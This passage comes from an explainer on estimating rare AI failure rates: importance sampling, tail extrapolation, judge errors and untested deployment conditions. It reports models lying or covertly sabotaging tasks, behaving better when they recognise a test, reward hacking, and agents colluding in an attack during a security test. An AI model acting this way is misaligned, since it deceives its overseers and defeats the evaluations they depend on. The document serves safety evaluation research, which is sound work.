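The simulated rate is 5.5 times too low. Rain acts as a hidden variable here, but the checks for slow samplers can't detect it because they would all use the same simulator. Whether we started chains from different points, tried a second proposal or planted events, the results would all be consistent with the same wrong rate.

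Driver behaviour can cause much larger errors, because a driver's habits persist. Suppose one driver in 100 is aggressive and makes a risky move at 30% of opportunities, while the others never do. A simulator that draws every move independently at the average rate of 0.3% gives a probability of 0.003⁵, or 2.4 × 10⁻¹³, for five risky moves in a row by the same driver. The true probability is 0.01 × 0.3⁵, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is a hundred million times higher. If the crash under study needs such a sequence, a biased sampler will produce many of them but give each far too little weight.

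Wu and Hilton make the same simplification by treating tokens as independent. In real requests, words depend on each other, and so do a user's successive messages. Someone who has just asked an agent to skip one safety check is probably more likely than average to ask it to skip another.

An evaluator who suspects a missing dependence may not have to repeat the simulations. The sampled crashes remain valid examples, and only D(x) in their weights has to change. In the rain example, the weight of every crash rises by a factor of 5.5. The evaluator can recompute the rate for several plausible models of traffic and report the range, as long as the original proposal gave adequate probability to the crashes that matter under each model.

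## From a tested rate to a rate in deployment

Recomputing the weights corrects for inputs the test sampled in the wrong proportions. An estimate of the failure rate in deployment also has to account for inputs the test never sampled, the judge's mistakes, and conditions that stay fixed during a test but change in deployment.

### Other wordings of the same request

A simple rewording can greatly change a request's failure rate. In another example from Angell and colleagues, Phi-4's estimated failure rate was 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ when the request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 0.19 when it asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread". A user who chose one of the 25 rewordings at random would therefore get a harmful answer at least 0.8% of the time, about 8,000 times as often as with the original wording.

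The highest of 25 estimates is probably too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore drew 100 plain answers to each of 100 requests, using both the original wording and the rewording with the highest estimate. With the rewording, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### The worst of many requests

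An evaluator may want to know how risky the worst request in a deployment will be. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose failure rate is at most τ. The worst of n requests has a rate of at most τ only if all n of them do. If the requests are independent draws from the same distribution, this has probability F(τ)ⁿ, so

P(worst of n requests has a rate above τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If one request in 1,000 has a failure rate above 1%, the chance of getting at least one such request is about 10% in 100 requests, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.99% in 10,000.

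A request with a 1% failure rate produces a failure about once in 100 answers, so the worst request matters most when somebody can send it repeatedly. If every request gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure depends on the failure rates only through their average, p̄.

Angell and colleagues tested the formula on their 7,725 rewordings, 25 for each of 309 requests. They put a random 30% in an evaluation set and treated the other 70% as the deployment. The estimate of F from the evaluation set predicted the worst-request risk in the deployment set well at several thresholds.

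However, the requests in the deployment set were probably not very new. If the split was over individual rewordings, as the description suggests, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a given request were in the deployment set was only about one in 7,500. The test therefore supports predictions about new wordings of known requests much more strongly than predictions about new requests.

Estimating F by counting also fails above the highest observed rate. If none of about 2,300 evaluation requests has a rate above τ, the estimated F(τ) is 1, and the formula gives zero risk for any n. But if one request in 10,000 has a rate above τ, a sample of 2,300 has a 79% chance of including none, while a million requests would include about 100.

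### Extrapolating to more requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the highest observed rate. They convert each request's failure rate p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, says that under fairly general conditions the highest of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family. They then treat the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of requests that score above ψ, as a straight line in the tail:

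ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative

One request in n exceeds the score at which S is 1/n, so that score is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

(The paper prints −b instead of +b here.) Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it to larger n.

On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one request in 100 has a failure rate above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has a rate above 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6, so the forecast is that one request in 10,000 has a rate above 3 × 10⁻⁵ and one in 100,000 has a rate above 4 × 10⁻⁴.

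They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated requests for each. They also tested how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The table shows average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the highest ones.

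| Quantity forecast | Tail line | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Worst request, harmful information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold, harmful information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of any harmful output | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst system prompt, misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts above a threshold, misaligned choice | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The tail line did better in every row, but some of its forecasts were far off. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-request forecasts for harmful information were within a factor of ten. If the average error of 1.7 covers the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the tail line's forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the normal curve.

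Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word in it, because this takes little computation, but a harmful answer can take many other forms. Angell and colleagues suggest using their weighted estimates instead. Dorman and colleagues suggest combining careful estimates for a few prompts with this kind of extrapolation, but neither paper tests the combination.

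The main assumption is that the ten highest scores already lie on the line that the rarer requests will follow. Extreme value theory does not guarantee this over several orders of magnitude. For example, the maxima of a normal distribution approach the Gumbel family, but the logarithm of the distribution's tail keeps bending downwards, so a straight line would give forecasts that are too high. This might explain why forecasts tended to be slightly too high in a separate test on choosing between models for generating attacks, and more so the further ahead they went.

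A cause of failure that the evaluation set misses could produce a much larger error in the other direction. Suppose one request in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model fail half the time. An evaluation set of 1,000 requests has a 99% chance of containing no such request, in which case the line describes only ordinary requests. In the example above, the forecast for one request in 100,000 would be 4 × 10⁻⁴, but a deployment of 100,000 requests would have a 63% chance of including one with a failure rate of 0.5. Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times the size of the evaluation set, and always drew both from the same distribution.

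### Extrapolating from a less safe model

An evaluator can also keep the request fixed and extrapolate from a less safe model to the original. In a 2026 forum post, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri do this with Qwen 3 4B and a version altered to stop it refusing requests. For each token, they mix the logits of the two models:

mixed logits = α × original logits + (1 − α) × altered logits

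The mixture is the altered model at α = 0 and the original at α = 1. They observed that when the rate of harmful answers is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. They therefore measure the rate at several values of α where harmful answers are still common, fit a line and extend it to α = 1. If the rate were 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.6, the estimate for the original model would be 10⁻⁶.

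Pernice and Aranguri report that their method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than plain sampling, but they were measuring how well it ranks requests. They took requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 tries and asked which would produce at least one in 100,000 tries. They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen request that would produce a harmful answer above one that wouldn't. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would leave this score unchanged, so it doesn't show whether the estimates are accurate. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling drew its answers from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used.

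Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide better evidence that such estimates are the right size. They take a model that was given extra training to make a failure rarer, reverse the change this training made to its token probabilities, and continue in the same direction past the original model's probabilities until failures become common.

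Their method needs only one batch of answers from the amplified model. The failure rate P(α) is the sum of the probabilities p_α(y) of all failing answers y, where α now measures how far they have pushed the model. The slope of the line is therefore

d ln P(α) / dα = average of d ln p_α(y) / dα over the failing answers

The token probabilities are enough to calculate the right-hand side. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵.

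Reichherzer and colleagues stress that they observed the straight line, and that it does not follow from how they change the token probabilities. In their main example, the line no longer held just above the range they had fitted.

The extrapolation would also be wrong if the model could produce harmful answers in a way that the alteration doesn't affect. Suppose the original Qwen model has such a second way, with probability 10⁻⁴ at every value of α. At α = 0.5 this would raise the measured rate from 10% to 10.01%, too little to notice, but 10⁻⁴ is a hundred times the rate extrapolated to α = 1.

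### Forecasts compared with real use

The most direct way to check a forecast is to compare it with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations from an earlier model's deployment, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next answer. Their forecast for each misbehaviour was the share of these answers that showed it.

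Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the deployment rates. The logarithms of the forecast and deployment rates had a correlation of 0.91. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed the forecasts before looking at the deployment rates, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

For 11 of 20 misbehaviours in GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than assuming that the rate would stay the same, but its average score was no better. It did better for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Comparison with the previous rate is a harder test than a correlation across misbehaviours, which can be high mainly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others.

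The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how training rewards a model. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones. If they had simulated the tools and the rest of the environment perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

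The study was designed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour at rates of about 3 in 100,000 or more, so it doesn't test forecasts of rates near 1 in a million. It also left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files.

### False alarms and missed failures

For very rare failures, most of the runs that a judge flags may be harmless. If the judge flags a share s of true failures and a share f of harmless runs, then

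measured rate = s p + f (1 − p)

Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁵, the judge catches every failure, and its false-alarm rate is 10⁻⁴. A million runs then contain about 10 true failures and 100 false alarms. About 91% of the reported failures are false alarms, and the measured rate is 11 times the true rate.

Subtracting the false-alarm rate works only if the evaluator knows it very precisely. Testing the judge on another million runs, all known to be harmless, would give about 100 false alarms, with a standard error of 10. That error alone is as large as the number of true failures.

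Having people reread the 110 flagged runs takes far fewer resources and is more informative. If the runs come from an altered model, the readers should start with those that have the largest weights, because one false alarm among them could account for most of the estimate.

Rereading flagged runs doesn't reveal the failures the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the estimate is half the true rate. The evaluator can measure s by giving the judge known failures, and an altered model can supply these in large numbers. But the result applies only to the kinds of failure the altered model produces. Angell and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could cause harm that the judge doesn't recognise.

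Williams and colleagues used the same automated graders before and after release. This makes the comparison fair, but any type of failure that the graders fail to detect would be missing from both rates. Agreement between the forecast and the rate measured in deployment therefore does not show that the graders are right.

### Conditions the test never included

Importance weights can change the proportions of the conditions in a test, but they cannot supply results for conditions that were absent from it. If a share u of use happens under untested conditions, then

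rate in use = (1 − u) × tested rate + u × untested rate

The failure rate in untested conditions could be anything from 0 to 1. Suppose the tested rate is 10⁻⁶, and in one task out of 10,000 the agent has a tool that it lacked in the test. From the test results alone, the overall rate could be as high as about 10⁻⁴. To claim a rate near 10⁻⁶, the evaluator has to test the agent with that tool or give another reason to think the agent is safe with it.

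Model updates can change the rate even when users and tools stay the same. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research with OpenAI, reports rates of covert actions, such as lying or secretly sabotaging a task. Anti-scheming training reduced the rate in OpenAI's o4-mini from 8.7% to 0.3%, but further training to improve the model's abilities raised it to 0.8%. An evaluator who reused the 0.3% measurement would have reported less than half the new rate.

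Rates also change while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during these periods, so new user behaviour was not the only possible cause. Users who want a harmful answer may also adapt to the model by sharing wordings that work and dropping the rest.

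Long agent runs can reach conditions that short tests never do. An agent might save a wrong assumption in its memory and act on it many tasks later. As in the earlier example of an agent that gradually stops following an instruction, a 100-turn test provides little evidence about a condition that takes 1,000 turns to develop.

Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to conversations by simulating the user and multiplying the weights from each turn. The combined weights would become more uneven as conversations grew longer, and the simulated user could behave differently from real users.

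### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Importance sampling doesn't correct for this, because the weights compare the original and altered models on the same test input. If the inputs look like tests, even a perfect estimate gives only the failure rate on such inputs.

The study by Apollo Research and OpenAI found a direct effect of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), covert actions became more common when the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and less common when they added such thoughts. The training against covert actions also made the models mention tests more often:

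| Model | Covert actions before training | Covert actions after | Mentions of a test before | Mentions of a test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

These mentions cannot account for the whole improvement. If the figures average over the same runs, the mentions explain at most 4.5 of the 12.6 percentage points for o3 and 5.5 of the 8.4 for o4-mini, even if every run that mentions a test would otherwise have included a covert action. Their true contribution is probably much smaller, but models may also recognise tests without saying so.

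On conversations representative of ordinary use, the same training reduced deception only from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI suggests test recognition as a possible factor in the difference, but it measured the two improvements differently, so the smaller one doesn't prove that test recognition inflated the larger one.

Training unrelated to safety can also make a model more likely to recognize a test. Apollo Research found that mentions of being tested rose from 2.0% in an early version of a model to 20.6% in a late version, during a training run aimed only at the model's abilities.

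Later work has looked for signs that models recognize tests without saying so. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark on which frontier models, when asked, told tests from real use with an AUROC of up to 0.83, and up to 0.95 for agent tasks. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the internal activations of each of the six models studied.

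Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study that found spoken recognition had only a limited effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1% between observed and unobserved conditions. These results are reassuring for common failures, but the rate of a rare failure could rise from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and the gap would still be well below 1%.

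A practical check is to compare how often the model mentions tests during the evaluation and in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this and finds similar rates for most of its safety evaluations, except one that tries to defeat the model's safeguards. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations prompted such recognition about as often as real ones, which is a good reason to base tests on real conversations where possible.

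### Failures that happen together

If each run has the tested failure rate, multiplying that rate by the number of runs gives the average number of failures, even if the failures are linked. But links change how the failures are spread over time. A million independent runs a day at a rate of 10⁻⁶ produce about one failure a day. If a shared cause, such as a faulty web page that many agents read, makes failures come in groups of 1,000, the average is the same, but a group occurs only about once every three years.

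Links between agents' failures also weaken safeguards that rely on several agents. If two agents each miss a dangerous command with probability 10⁻⁶ and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 10⁻¹². If half of one agent's misses have a cause that also makes the other miss, the chance is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is 500,000 times as high.

When agents can influence each other, even the average may be wrong, because a rate measured on one agent at a time leaves out that influence. Suppose each failing agent causes an average of R others to fail. If R is below 1 and there are many agents, the total number of failures is the original number divided by 1 − R, so with an R of 0.9 the total is ten times the original number. If R is 1 or more, one failure could spread through much of the system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that hundreds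 of supposedly isolated agents had communicated and joined the same attack during a security test.

### What to report with a rate

Readers need enough information to judge which uses the rate applies to. The evaluator should state:

1. The event, with its exact definition and the unit of counting, such as a message or a task.
2. The inputs, including where they came from, the dates they cover, and which kinds of use they leave out.
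3. The judge, with its measured rates of false alarms and missed failures, and how many flagged runs people reread.
4. The method, including the proposal or collective variable, the numbers of runs and failures, the effective sample size and the interval. If the rate is an extrapolation, the report should give the range of the data and the assumed shape of the tail.
5. The checks for missing routes and slow variables, including any that failed or that the evaluator could not do.
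6. The conditions held fixed, such as the model version, tools, memory, length of run and number of interacting agents, and any evidence that the model recognised the test.

If a test finds no failures, the report should give the 3/N upper limit described earlier. Reichherzer and colleagues cite a study that found no cases of a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, which gives an upper limit of about one in 1,000.

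For an agent that might delete important data, a report could give an estimated rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ per task for the failure routes found, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, based on 900 failures with an effective sample size of 250. It would also give an upper limit of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for all routes together, because the unaltered agent produced no failures in 100,000 tasks. It would state that every task had fewer than 50 turns and involved a single agent with no memory of earlier tasks. An operator who then switched on memory would know that neither the estimate nor the upper limit covered the new setup.
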